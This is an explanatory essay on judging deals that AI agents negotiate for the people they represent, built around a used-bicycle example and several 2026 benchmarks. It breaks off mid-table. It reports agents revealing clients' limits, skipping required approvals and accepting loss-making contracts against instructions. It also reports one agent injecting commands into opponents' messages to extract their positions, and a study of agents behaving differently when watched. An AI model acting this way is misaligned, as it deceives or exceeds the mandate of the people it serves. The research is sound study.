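# How to judge bargains that AI agents strike for the people they represent

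## What does it mean for an AI agent to bargain for someone?

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out tasks for a person, with some freedom in how it does them. Most agents today run on large language models. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe agents as autonomous systems that act for human principals and can search, negotiate and transact directly in a market. Some of their tasks are bargains, such as haggling over the price of a used bicycle, disputing a hospital bill or renewing a software contract. The person the agent represents then pays or receives the money without having seen the exchange.

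An AI agent bargains for someone when it makes or accepts offers in that person's name. Economists and lawyers call the represented person the principal. The other side, called the counterparty, may be a human or another agent. Judging such a bargain means assessing how the represented person fared, regardless of how well the agent talked.

### A bicycle for $92

Suppose a buyer wants a seller's used bicycle. A shop across town has an equally good one for $100, and the seller has a standing offer of $60 from a dealer. The buyer and seller each send an agent, and the agents settle at $92.

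A party's fallback is what it gets if there is no deal. The buyer's fallback is to buy the shop's bicycle for $100, and the seller's is to sell to the dealer for $60. The fallback determines the party's reservation price, which is the worst price the party would accept. Here that is $100 for the buyer and $60 for the seller. If the shop cut its price to $85 on the morning of the sale, the buyer's reservation price would drop to $85, and the same $92 bargain would leave her $7 worse off than buying from the shop.

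Every price between $60 and $100 leaves both sides better off than no deal. These prices make up the bargaining range, also known as the zone of possible agreement. The total gain over both fallbacks is the surplus. Write *p* for the price, *b* for the buyer's reservation price and *s* for the seller's:

- buyer's gain = *b* − *p* = 100 − 92 = $8
- seller's gain = *p* − *s* = 92 − 60 = $32
- surplus = (*b* − *p*) + (*p* − *s*) = *b* − *s* = $40

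The price cancels out of the last line, so any price in the range creates the same $40 and only determines how the two sides split it, at least while price is the only thing under discussion. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of negotiating agents, uses the same definitions and reports a party's gain as a fraction of the width of the range. For the bicycle buyer, that gives 8/40, or 0.20. If *b* is lower than *s*, there is no range, and any agreement leaves at least one side worse off than its fallback.

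The remaining term is the mandate, which is what the represented person has authorised the agent to do and within what limits. It can differ from the reservation price. The buyer could tell her agent to accept any price up to $80, to ask her about anything between $80 and $100, and to refuse anything higher. The agent would then need her approval to close at $92. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, built 1,764 test negotiations around mandates with two thresholds of this kind, and in 30% of the situations the simulated client tightened the limit partway through.

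She could also just say that her budget is $100, but that is riskier than it sounds. In the simulated consumer markets of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyer agents with a budget at or above the retail price tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget, while agents with tighter budgets bargained harder. If her agent behaved like the first group, it would accept $92 without trying for a lower price.

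### One agent each, or one agent for many

In the bicycle sale, each agent represents one person. An agent can also bargain for a group, such as the tenants of a building, the workers in a plant or the claimants in a lawsuit. If the members want different things, "the gain of the represented side" has no single value.

Suppose an agent bargains for ten tenants whose landlord offers either $40 a month off everyone's rent or a new heating system. Seven tenants plan to stay and value the heating at $60 a month each. The other three will move out before winter and have no use for it. The heating is worth $420 a month to the group and the rent cut $400, so an agent that maximises the total takes the heating, and three tenants get nothing. An agent that follows the majority does the same, while one that protects the worst-off member takes the rent cut. Any of these agents could honestly report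 that it got the tenants the best deal on offer. Choosing between the offers takes a rule for combining the tenants' wishes, not just bargaining skill, and if the tenants don't pick a rule, the agent will end up applying one anyway. Setting the mandate is also harder for a group, because ten tenants first need a way of agreeing on a limit, whereas one bicycle buyer can tighten hers with a message.

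Researchers face the same choice when they score negotiations with many parties. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), a replication of an earlier six-party benchmark, uses two success measures. The lenient measure counts a final proposal as acceptable if two particular parties reach their minimum and at most one of the six falls short. The strict measure requires all six to reach their minimum. Each party in the benchmark has its own agent, but the counting works the same way when one agent represents a group. A tenants' agent graded on the lenient measure could pass even if every deal it made left one tenant below their minimum.

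### Why a closed deal says so little

An agent that buys the bicycle at $61 and an agent that buys it at $99 have the same deal rate. Zhang and colleagues ran each of 13 language models through 1,800 simulated price negotiations. They had programmed the counterparty, including its reservation price, so they could compute the surplus. Every model except GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, closed more than 93% of the negotiations in which a bargaining range existed. Yet among the models that closed at least 97%, the average share of the surplus ranged from 0.52 to 0.69, and the model with the highest deal rate, 99.9%, got 0.52. A mechanical rule that moved 30% of the remaining distance to its reservation price with each offer also closed 99.9%, but its average share was 0.39. On a $40 surplus, 0.69 is about $28, 0.52 is about $21 and 0.39 is about $16. The bicycle buyer got $8, about half the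 mechanical rule's average.

An agent can fail its client by agreeing to a deal. If the dealer had offered the seller $110, no price would have suited both sides, and the right result would have been no deal. A third of the negotiations in *TERMS-Bench* were of this sort. Of the 13 models tested, 12 never agreed to a price in such a case, and the other did so in 0.17% of them. Liu found more failures with a stricter test that also covers how the agent behaved while negotiating. Across 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty that a human agent would owe, for instance because the agent had revealed its client's limit or skipped a required approval. Liu ran these models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or turned low, so stronger set-ups might do better. Deal rate ranked the models in much the same order as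 the stricter test did. It therefore seems to be a usable rough guide to which model is better, but a very poor guide to whether a particular person's deal was sound.

Most real bargains involve more than a price, so poor bargaining can shrink the surplus as well as divide it badly. Suppose the seller owns a bicycle lock he no longer needs, and the buyer would otherwise spend $15 on one. Adding the lock costs the seller nothing and raises the surplus from $40 to $55. An agreement is Pareto optimal if no other possible agreement would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The sale without the lock is not Pareto optimal, because adding the lock at the same price would make the buyer better off and the seller no worse off.

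In *Mind or Message?* (2026), pairs of AI agents negotiated packages of several issues. They reached agreement in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, after about six turns on average, and the transcripts read as competent. Yet only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto optimal, and the average agreement left 20.5% of the available joint value unused. A package drawn at random from all those both sides would accept does about as well, since it is Pareto optimal 1.1% of the time and leaves 24.1% unused on average.

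### What to compare a deal with

A gain of $8 is measured against a baseline. The useful baseline is a counterfactual deal, which is what the same person would have got with another agent, by bargaining in person, or under other rules. The verdict on the same $92 deal depends on which baseline is used. In this table, the prices for bargaining in person, for a human representative and for a better agent are assumptions, and the rest follows from the example.

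| Baseline | Price | Buyer's gain | The $92 deal is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deal | none | $0 | $8 better |
| Bargaining in person | $85 | $15 | $7 worse |
| Human representative with a $30 fee | $75 | $25 − $30 = −$5 | $13 better |
| Better agent | $72 | $28 | $20 worse |
| Equal split of the surplus | $80 | $20 | $12 worse |

No deal is an easy baseline to use, but a low one, because any price inside the bargaining range beats it. In a transcript from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), two sides divide $100. The agent reports that the counterparty held firm at $43 and asks its user to approve keeping $57. The user approves, reasoning that $57 beats the $0 from no deal and that the agent already had permission to give the counterparty $43 if it refused $42. Both points are correct, but keeping $10 would also have beaten no deal.

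Most people would probably compare an agent's bargain with the one they would have struck themselves. That comparison is hard to observe because the same person can't make the same deal both with and without an agent, so researchers compare people who use an agent with people who don't. In the multi-party trading game of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants who used an available AI advisor accepted 40.3% of the offers they received, while those who declined to use it accepted 49.8%. For an AI delegate, the figures were 45.9% and 50.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants chose whether to use the tool, so users and non-users may have differed from the start. Accepting fewer offers also doesn't mean that users ended up with more.

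A comparison between an AI agent and a human representative should count the human's fee. Nobody hires a lawyer over a $40 surplus, though somebody might over a hospital bill or a pay offer. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has argued, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, that powerful models could bring negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative. For these people, an agent's result should be compared with what they would have got by bargaining alone or not bargaining, rather than with what a lawyer would have got.

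That last possibility is common in business. Vertice (2026), which sells a negotiating agent and so has an interest in the claim, reports that one in seven software contracts renews automatically without oversight. When a contract would otherwise renew this way, the baseline for judging the agent's bargain is the vendor's own price.

Comparing an agent's deal with one a better agent struck shows how much the choice of software costs the person represented. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an in-house marketplace experiment, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 when one model represented the seller and $38 when another did. In a simulation, researchers can also compute the best possible play and compare the agent's result with that. The strongest models in *TERMS-Bench* earned about 77% of what the best strategy against its programmed counterparty would have earned, though that strategy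 may not be the best against people.

Calculating an equal split requires both reservation prices, and each side has good reason to hide its own. Comparing a deal with an equal split also measures how the pair divided the gains rather than how well each agent served its person. The seller's agent won $32 of the $40, which was an excellent result for the seller. When two agents negotiate over price alone, they cannot both get more than half, so a standard that required every agent to do so would fail at least one of them every time.

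### Where such agents are at work at the end of 2026

Press coverage often lumps together agents that negotiate and agents that only choose and pay. Negotiating agents are mostly used in company purchasing. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them for supplier deals in volumes that no human team could manage, and that the resulting contracts are binding. Vertice claims that its agent, which works either alone or with a person reviewing each round, has conducted more than 4,000 negotiations covering $500 million of software spending, with an average saving of 18%. The size of a saving depends on the baseline, and in one of the company's examples the baseline is the previous year's spending, which doesn't show what a human buyer would have achieved.

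Private individuals still seem to use AI agents for negotiation mostly in experiments. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company has also consulted law firms about how an agent should press a client's case without crushing the other side. Realtid, citing the Financial Times, lists the intended uses as haggling over goods, handling disputes with customer service and negotiating pay offers. One idea under study is a document, similar to a power of attorney, in which the user approves the agent's task and rules. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times.

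Consumer shopping agents mostly choose products and pay for them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026 for a limited group of American subscribers. Its agents find products and complete the purchase, but the user approves each payment and retailers keep control of their prices, according to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026), citing Reuters. Walmart has announced agent profiles with spending limits of, for example, $50, $100 or $200, according to Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. A spending limit is about the simplest form of mandate. Amazon's assistant can place an order once the price falls to a level the user has set, according to Jagran's *AI शॉपिंग एजेंट्स की एंट्री*.

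None of these three systems haggles. A buyer who values a bicycle at $100 and pays a posted price of $92 still gains $8, but her agent can affect that gain only by choosing what to buy, where and when. The choice of product depends on the software. A writer for Search Engine Journal ran six product searches, giving three Claude models the same 20 products for each search and no further preferences. The three models did not all favour the same product in any of the searches.

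People still spend little through AI agents. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that agents will complete $1.44 billion of American online retail sales from end to end in 2026. According to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet*, Meta's Muse agent has over 10 million users, but DoorDash and Uber report relatively few orders from agents.

### What an evaluation has to answer

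For the bicycle buyer, the price is only the start. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people who adopt agents trade the quality of a decision against the effort it saves them, so a buyer who spent two minutes and gained $8 may be happier than one who spent an evening and gained $20. An evaluation of her bargain would have to ask:

- How much of the $40 did she get, and how much could she have got?
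- Would she still accept $92 after learning that the seller would have taken $60?
- Do people like her, with a cheaper agent or less money, regularly come out worse than others?
- How much work did it take to tell the agent what she wanted? Anthropic found that the book market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their people, and supplying information takes time.
- Which choices did the agent make that she would rather have made herself?
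- What was the agent allowed to do to get its price, and what did it owe the seller, if anything?
- If she regrets the purchase the next morning, who can change or undo it?

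## How good a deal did the agent get?

The bicycle buyer's agent closed the sale but won its client only $8 of the $40 surplus, so it does perfectly if scored on closing the deal but poorly if scored on its share of the surplus. Researchers use both scores and several others, and the choice of score can reverse a ranking of agents.

### The usual measures, applied to the bicycle

The agreement rate is the number of deals divided by the number of negotiations. The share of possible surplus realised, which economists often call efficiency, is the two sides' combined gain divided by the largest combined gain possible. Pareto efficiency, also called Pareto optimality, is a yes-or-no test. A person's share of the surplus is their own gain divided by the largest combined gain possible.

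The table applies these measures to the $92 sale. In the middle column, price is the only thing to settle. In the right-hand column, the agents could also have included the seller's spare lock, worth $15 to the buyer, but didn't.

| Measure | Price only | Lock available but left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Possible surplus realised | 40/40 = 1.00 | 40/55 = 0.73 |
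| Pareto efficient | yes | no |
| Buyer's share | 8/40 = 0.20 | 8/55 = 0.15 |
| Seller's share | 32/40 = 0.80 | 32/55 = 0.58 |

In price bargaining the two shares always sum to 1:

(*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) + (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*) = 1

A high share is therefore a sensible goal for one person's agent, but not all agents can achieve it. If every buyer and seller used the same agent, the average share would be 0.5, no matter how good the agent was.

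With the lock available, the shares sum to 0.73, and the missing 0.27 is the $15 that nobody got. Adding the lock at the same $92 would raise the buyer's share from 0.15 to 0.42 and leave the seller's at 0.58. Someone who runs a marketplace and wants all its users to do well should probably track the surplus realised. A buyer choosing an agent cares about her own gain, preferably measured in dollars, since a share of 0.2 is $8 on this bicycle and could be $800 on a hospital bill.

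### The Nash solution and unequal fallbacks

To call a share of 0.2 too low, an evaluator needs some idea of the right share. The best-known answer in bargaining theory is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. For the bicycle, that means the price *p* that maximises

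(100 − *p*) × (*p* − 60)

At $92 the product is 8 × 32 = 256. At $70 it is 30 × 10 = 300, and it peaks at $80, where it is 20 × 20 = 400. By this standard the buyer overpaid by $12. The peak is always at (*b* + *s*)/2, halfway between the reservation prices. If the lock comes with the bicycle, the product becomes (115 − *p*) × (*p* − 60) and peaks at $87.50, where each side gains $27.50.

Suppose again that the shop cuts its price to $85. The bargaining range shrinks from $40 to $25, and the Nash price falls to (85 + 60)/2 = $72.50. The seller's "fair" price is $7.50 lower, although neither he nor his bicycle has changed. Suppose instead that the buyer's fallback is again $100, but the dealer withdraws the $60 offer and the seller can only scrap the bicycle for nothing. The Nash price is then $50. Each dollar by which a person's fallback worsens moves the price 50 cents against that person.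 The Nash solution splits the gains from this one bargain equally, but the price still reflects any inequality the two people brought to it.

How much a party needs the money makes no difference either. If every dollar matters twice as much to the buyer, the product doubles at every price, so it still peaks at $80.

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) use other reference points in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*. They score job contracts against the contract that does the most for whichever side does worse. Applied to the two gains from the bicycle sale, that rule also gives $80, and this price changes with the fallbacks in the same way. For games in which two players divide a pool of goods, they look for efficient divisions that are also envy-free, meaning that neither player would rather have the other's pile. Envy-freeness ignores fallbacks. It suits the division of a common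 pool, but it isn't obvious how to apply it to a sale.

A price $12 above the Nash price is decent evidence that the seller's agent outbargained the buyer's. The Nash formula builds in a worse price for people with poor alternatives, and whether that is fair is a separate question from how well the agents bargained.

### SocialReasoning-Bench

All of these measures except the agreement rate depend on what the deal is worth to each side, and in a real sale nobody knows both values. Experimenters avoid this problem by telling each agent what every outcome is worth to its imaginary client, which lets them compute the surplus exactly.

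Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) does this in two settings. In the calendar setting, an agent manages a user's calendar for one day and receives a meeting request from another agent. It knows how much its user likes each time slot, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the requestor's preferences are the reverse. At least three slots are free on both calendars, but the requestor always first asks for a time when the user is already booked. In the marketplace setting, a buyer's agent negotiates the price of a single product. Each side has a private reservation price, and some price is always acceptable to both, but the seller always opens above the buyer's limit.

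The outcome score runs from 0, the best result for the counterparty, to 1, the best result for the user. In the marketplace, the score is the buyer's share of the surplus, so the $92 bicycle would score 0.2.

A second score, called due diligence, is meant to separate skill from luck. If the seller's agent had opened at $65, a buyer's agent that said yes at once would score 35/40, or 0.88, without having done anything for its client. Microsoft therefore wrote a fixed set of rules for a reasonable agent, which gathers relevant information before acting, opens with a position that favours its client and concedes only after it has exhausted the better options. The due-diligence score is the proportion of decisions in which the tested agent did what the reasonable agent would have done. Cutting both scores at 0.5 produces four classes:

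| | Due diligence below 0.5 | Due diligence 0.5 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome 0.5 or more | Lucky | Robust |
| Outcome below 0.5 | Negligent | Ineffective |

The researchers tested GPT-4.1 with step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash at high reasoning settings. The counterparty was always Gemini 3 Flash at a medium setting, and it made the first proposal. Each negotiation could last at most ten rounds.

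Almost every negotiation ended in a deal, but in the marketplace all four models had average outcome scores at or near zero. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of marketplace tasks. The other three were ineffective in roughly 90%, meaning they followed a respectable procedure but still gave nearly everything away.

A plausible reason is that the seller opened above the buyer's limit and then came down. If a bicycle seller opens at $115 and drops to $99, an agent that is satisfied with any price under $100 will accept and score 0.03. Buyer agents with generous budgets behaved similarly in *The Automated but Risky Game*.

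Results were better in the calendar setting, where every model was robust in more than half of the tasks. GPT-4.1 reached 63% and Gemini 3 Flash 90%. Yet Microsoft also reports that calendar outcomes were below the midpoint on average. If both findings describe the same runs, most of Gemini 3 Flash's good outcomes must have been barely above 0.5, so a "robust" result may be little better than an even split.

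Stronger instructions helped somewhat. The basic prompt gave the agent only its role and a description of its tools, while the "defensive" prompt also told it to consult every available source and push for the best possible outcome for the user. GPT-5.4 improved most, by 0.21 in the calendar setting and 0.12 in the marketplace, while GPT-4.1 barely changed. A score that starts near zero and rises by 0.12 is still far below an equal split.

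The researchers also tested agents against counterparties that tried to manipulate them. In the calendar setting, the three models other than Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with a manipulative requestor, and their outcomes got substantially worse. They refused more often in the marketplace, but when they did deal with a manipulative seller, they got about as little as they had from an honest one.

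The agents were given the client's preferences, so their low marketplace scores reflect poor bargaining, at least against this one seller, rather than a misunderstanding of the client. A real user would first have to explain her preferences to the agent, which is a separate source of error.

The outcome score also fails to measure losses, because any price at or above the buyer's limit scores 0. Paying $130 for the bicycle would get the same score as paying $100, although it would leave the buyer $30 worse off than going to the shop.

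Microsoft lists other limits. The scoring treats all counterparties alike, whereas a sensible assistant would push harder against a stranger than against its user's boss. Every task has two parties who never meet again, and all the scenarios come from American business life in English. Many delegated tasks, such as drafting a delicate message, have no clear range of acceptable outcomes to score against.

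### The same model at 0 and at 0.8

Microsoft's test does not cover GPT-5.5 or any model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has released since. Hua and colleagues, who also work at Microsoft, ran GPT-5.5 and several older models on adapted versions of the same two tasks. They also trained a small 4-billion-parameter model, rewarding it after each negotiation according to what it had won for its client.

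| Model | Calendar | Marketplace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model before training | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Small model trained on that task | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

GPT-4.1 got almost nothing in the original marketplace but scores 0.80 in the adapted one, so the last row doesn't prove that the problem is solved. The model hasn't changed, so the difference must come from the set-up. One possible cause is the opponents, since Hua and colleagues used three in their final evaluations and the original used one. A score like this depends on the model, the opponent and the instructions together. Within the adapted test, GPT-5.5 is clearly ahead of GPT-4.1 on price but only slightly ahead on scheduling, and the versions in between did worse than GPT-4.1 on both.

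The training results are probably more useful to someone choosing an agent. Buyers opened below their target price 78% of the time after training, compared with 3% before. But training on one task did not reliably improve performance on others. Training on the marketplace raised the small model's score in another price-haggling game from 0.32 to 0.50 but slightly lowered its calendar score. Training on the calendar cut the price-haggling score from 0.32 to 0.17. A good record in buying things is therefore weak evidence that an agent will get its user a decent meeting time.

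### Similar totals from different bargaining

None of these scores shows how a person would have done in the agent's place. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people and several kinds of software play the same trading game. Each game had three players and two, three or four colours of chip, and each player started with ten chips of every colour. Everyone valued green chips at $0.50. For each other colour, each player had a private value drawn at random from between $0.10 and $1.00. A player who valued blue chips at $0.20 could sell one to a player who valued them at $0.90, and the two could share the $0.70 difference. Each player made three proposals, so a game had nine turns.

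People played 144 games against each other. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and groups of "Bayesian" agents. The Bayesian agents ran a purpose-built program that kept a list of the values the other players might have and used each acceptance or refusal to rule some out. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for its own agent.

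To measure efficiency, the researchers computed the distribution of chips with the highest total value that left nobody worse off than at the start. Groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of that maximum, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o achieved between 54% and 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro between 42% and 45%. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o got 62% and people got 59%. Computing the maximum requires knowing everybody's values. Theorists have proved that when values are private, no bargaining procedure can guarantee reaching the maximum while also giving everyone a reason to be honest, so a score of 80% is better than it looks.

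People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other language models usually accepted. They also missed better trades later because they had already given away the chips they needed. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused.

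We can't tell from a group total whether this generosity is harmful. When one GPT-4o agent gives too much to another, the loss and the gain cancel, and the group's total looks as good as the humans'. If a real person's agent behaved that way towards a tougher stranger, she would bear the loss without sharing in the gain. Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so they did not measure how large that loss would be. Both language models also date from May 2024, although the two newer ones the researchers tried, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, could not reliably propose valid trades.

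Each human player received a $4 fee plus the dollar gain from one randomly chosen game, so a chip labelled $0.90 could be worth $0.90 to them. That makes the human figures good evidence of how people trade for money with strangers. But these players were trading for themselves, and none of the software was trading on a person's behalf.

### The cost of delay

The same deal can be worth less if it comes later. Liang and Xu (2026) account for this in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a study of 9,840 negotiations between agents running on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller who makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer who will resell it for 60 bargain over the quantity and the total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will be high or low, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They alternate offers for up to ten rounds and get nothing if they fail to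 agree.

Each side has a patience factor δ between 0 and 1. A profit π agreed in round *t* counts as δ<sup>*t*−1</sup> × π. If both bicycle agents had δ = 0.9 and settled in round three, the $40 surplus would count as 0.9² × $40 = $32.40. A less patient buyer with δ = 0.4 would value her $8 profit at 0.4² × $8 = $1.28.

The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of the main negotiations and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus before any deduction for delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark, an equilibrium in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and revises those beliefs as offers arrive. With delay counted, the agents realised 66.2% of the possible surplus and the benchmark 96.4%. The agents lost between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus to delay alone, depending on how patient the two sides were.

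Counting delay also removes the advantage of the stronger models. The flagship models realised 98.9% of the surplus and the weakest tier 91.0%, but the flagships took half a round longer on average. After the deduction for delay, the figures are 65.3% and 65.4%.

The discounted figure matters more when rounds are slow. Two agents can exchange offers in seconds, so the bicycle buyer would lose nothing by waiting for a third round. If a manager has to approve every offer, three rounds might take a week. Liang and Xu call the discounted figure a stress test, not an estimate of anyone's real impatience.

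The weakest tier has a more serious problem that neither efficiency figure shows. In 19.2% of its negotiations, an agent accepted a contract that lost money for its own side, despite instructions to refuse such offers. The rate was 0.6% in the middle tier and zero among the flagships. A contract can create a large total profit while leaving one party with a loss, so an evaluator needs to check each side's gain separately.

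An agent's share of the surplus should also be judged separately for buying and selling. When a model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer's side got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models, which left Qwen's sellers 30%. When Alibaba's flagship sold to the other two companies' flagships, it kept only 27%. Someone choosing an agent to sell for her should therefore ignore its record as a buyer.

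The instructions mattered even more. The stated patience factors accounted for 90% of the variation in shares in the experiment. A firm can set its agent's patience, so a company in a hurry could instruct its agent to bargain as though it had plenty of time. The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory, because the experiment gave both agents both patience factors as facts, while a real counterparty would have good reason to doubt a claim of endless patience.

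Assigned preferences seem less artificial here than in most experiments, because a firm does want profit and its accounts show roughly what a contract yields. The fallback is less realistic, because the researchers set it to zero for both sides, while a real buyer can usually turn to another supplier.

### Opening offers and knowledge of the other side

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents get better deals when they know what the other side wants. The agents negotiated simulated car sales covering ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, model, colour and warranty. Each term had a randomly drawn importance for each side. In some negotiations, the buyer's agent, the seller's agent or both received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations, and the main experiments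 used the model Qwen3-235B.

Utility in this study runs from 0, the worst contract allowed, to 1, the client's ideal.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller's agent had the information, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The standard error on each average was almost 0.02, so the seller's loss could be chance. The figures show no sign that the seller benefited from knowing more.

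In their written reasoning, the agents correctly identified the other side's priorities early on. Sellers then used this knowledge to accommodate the buyer without getting anything in return. Where the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got about the same price as sellers who didn't.

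In 123 negotiations over one type of car, the final price was closely related to the first price anyone proposed and only weakly related to how much either client cared about price. This correlation doesn't show that the opening offer caused the final price, because opening prices were not assigned at random. An agent that opened aggressively may also have held out longer.

An attempt to fix the bargaining required agents to write down, before each offer, something to concede and something to demand in exchange. Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals came no closer to being Pareto efficient. Their average distance from the Nash solution fell from 0.228 to 0.207, a change within the margin of error.

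Real car buyers don't have randomly drawn preferences, and a utility of zero represents the worst contract on the menu, not what the client could get from another dealer. We therefore can't tell from a utility of 0.65 whether the buyer should have gone elsewhere. The comparison between informed and uninformed agents is more reliable, because the clients were equally artificial in every condition.

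If opening prices affect the final price this much, evaluators should record who opened and at what price, and let each side open half the time. In Microsoft's marketplace, the seller always opened, with a price above the buyer's limit. That rule may partly explain those near-zero scores.

### How the other side felt about it

A bargain's effect on the relationship matters more to a tenant, who will deal with the same landlord for years, than to someone buying a bicycle from a seller they may never see again. An agent that wins the tenant $20 a month off the rent by infuriating the landlord may have done her a disservice. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) measured how bargaining affects the relationship in a competition at MIT. Participants wrote instructions for agents, and every agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a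 job offer. The first version of the study covers 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. The later version covers 286 participants and 182,812 negotiations, by Liang and Xu's count. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from the instructions.

The organisers scored each agent on the value it claimed for its own side, the value it created for both sides, the number of turns it needed and the impression it left. The counterparty rated that impression by filling in the subjective value inventory, a questionnaire that negotiation researchers developed for people. Another language model rated how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was.

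Warm agents closed more deals in all three scenarios. In the rental and job negotiations, which had several issues, they also earned more points for their own side. But when a negotiation ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones.

How we count failed negotiations can therefore change which agent looks better. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations with an average gain of $18 per deal, and a tough agent closes 60% with an average of $24. The tough agent is ahead by $6 if we count only the deals, but the warm agent is ahead, $16.20 to $14.40, if we count each failure as a gain of zero. The second calculation is the right one for the person being represented, provided she gains nothing without a deal.

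*The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh's MIT article about the published study, quotes a caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the researchers. Warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other treats it. A weak fallback already lowers a person's Nash share, and it may also lead the other side to treat her less courteously.

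The agent that claimed the most value slipped commands into its messages that got opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions, and then pressed them on price. It ranked in the bottom 4% of all agents for the impression it left. The best all-round agent prepared a detailed plan before making any offer and guarded the plan against such commands. It closed 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for the impression it left, which suggests that an agent can get a good deal and still leave the other side content.

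It is doubtful that a language model's answers to a questionnaire count as feelings, so Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate against the agents, 1,550 times in all. People's ratings and the software's ratings correlated at *r* = 0.54, which means one accounts for about 29% of the variation in the other. The software ratings can therefore serve as a rough screen, but they can't replace the human ones. The researchers also estimated that a reliable ranking would take at least 100 human negotiations per agent, far more than they had.

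These 259 people were the closest the competition came to having real parties, but they negotiated against the agents. The researchers had invented the landlords, tenants and job candidates whom the agents represented, along with their preferences, so they had no represented people to question.

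## Do the represented people accept the deal once they know the facts?

Unlike an invented tenant, a real bicycle buyer can say what she thinks of her deal. If her agent buys the bicycle for $92, which is $8 less than the shop charges, she will probably say she is happy with it. She may want to change her answer if she then learns that the seller would have taken $60.

### Satisfaction, advance consent and informed acceptance

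Satisfaction is how pleased a person is with a deal, given whatever she knows about it. Advance consent is the permission she gave in the mandate, before the bargaining started. Informed acceptance is her approval of a finished deal after someone has told her the facts that bear on its quality.

A person can consent to a deal in advance, be satisfied with it, or accept it once she knows the facts, and any of these can happen without the others. A buyer who tells her agent to spend up to $100 has consented in advance to paying $92, and she may be satisfied with that price until she hears about the $60. Another buyer sets a limit of $80, and her agent pays $85 by mistake. She never consented to that price, but she might well accept it once she learns that every other bicycle in town costs more.

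Advance consent also covers many deals that the person never thinks about. In Project Deal, an office marketplace, one employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. He had agreed to let the agent buy things without asking, so the agent had not overstepped. Anthropic concedes that a person probably wouldn't have bought the same snowboard again.

Companies will probably report satisfaction, because it is the easiest of the three to measure, but it can be a poor guide to results. In *Choose Your Agent*, 243 participants each played one trading game with an AI advisor, one with a coach that commented on their own proposals and one with a delegate that could play for them. The advisor was the favourite for 44% of participants and the delegate for only 19%. Yet only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. Participants were comparing types of help,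 so the result is only indirect evidence about how well people can judge a particular deal.

### What the buyer would have to know

The table lists facts that could matter to the bicycle buyer. The refused offer and the commission are assumptions, and the other figures come from the earlier examples and tests.

| Fact | In the bicycle sale | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The terms | $92, without the lock | Little, if she can read the agreement itself |
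| Offers the agent refused | $84 for collection next week | Someone has to keep the messages |
| The agent's quality | Its model won 52% of the surplus in tests, the best one 69% | Scores change with the opponent and the instructions |
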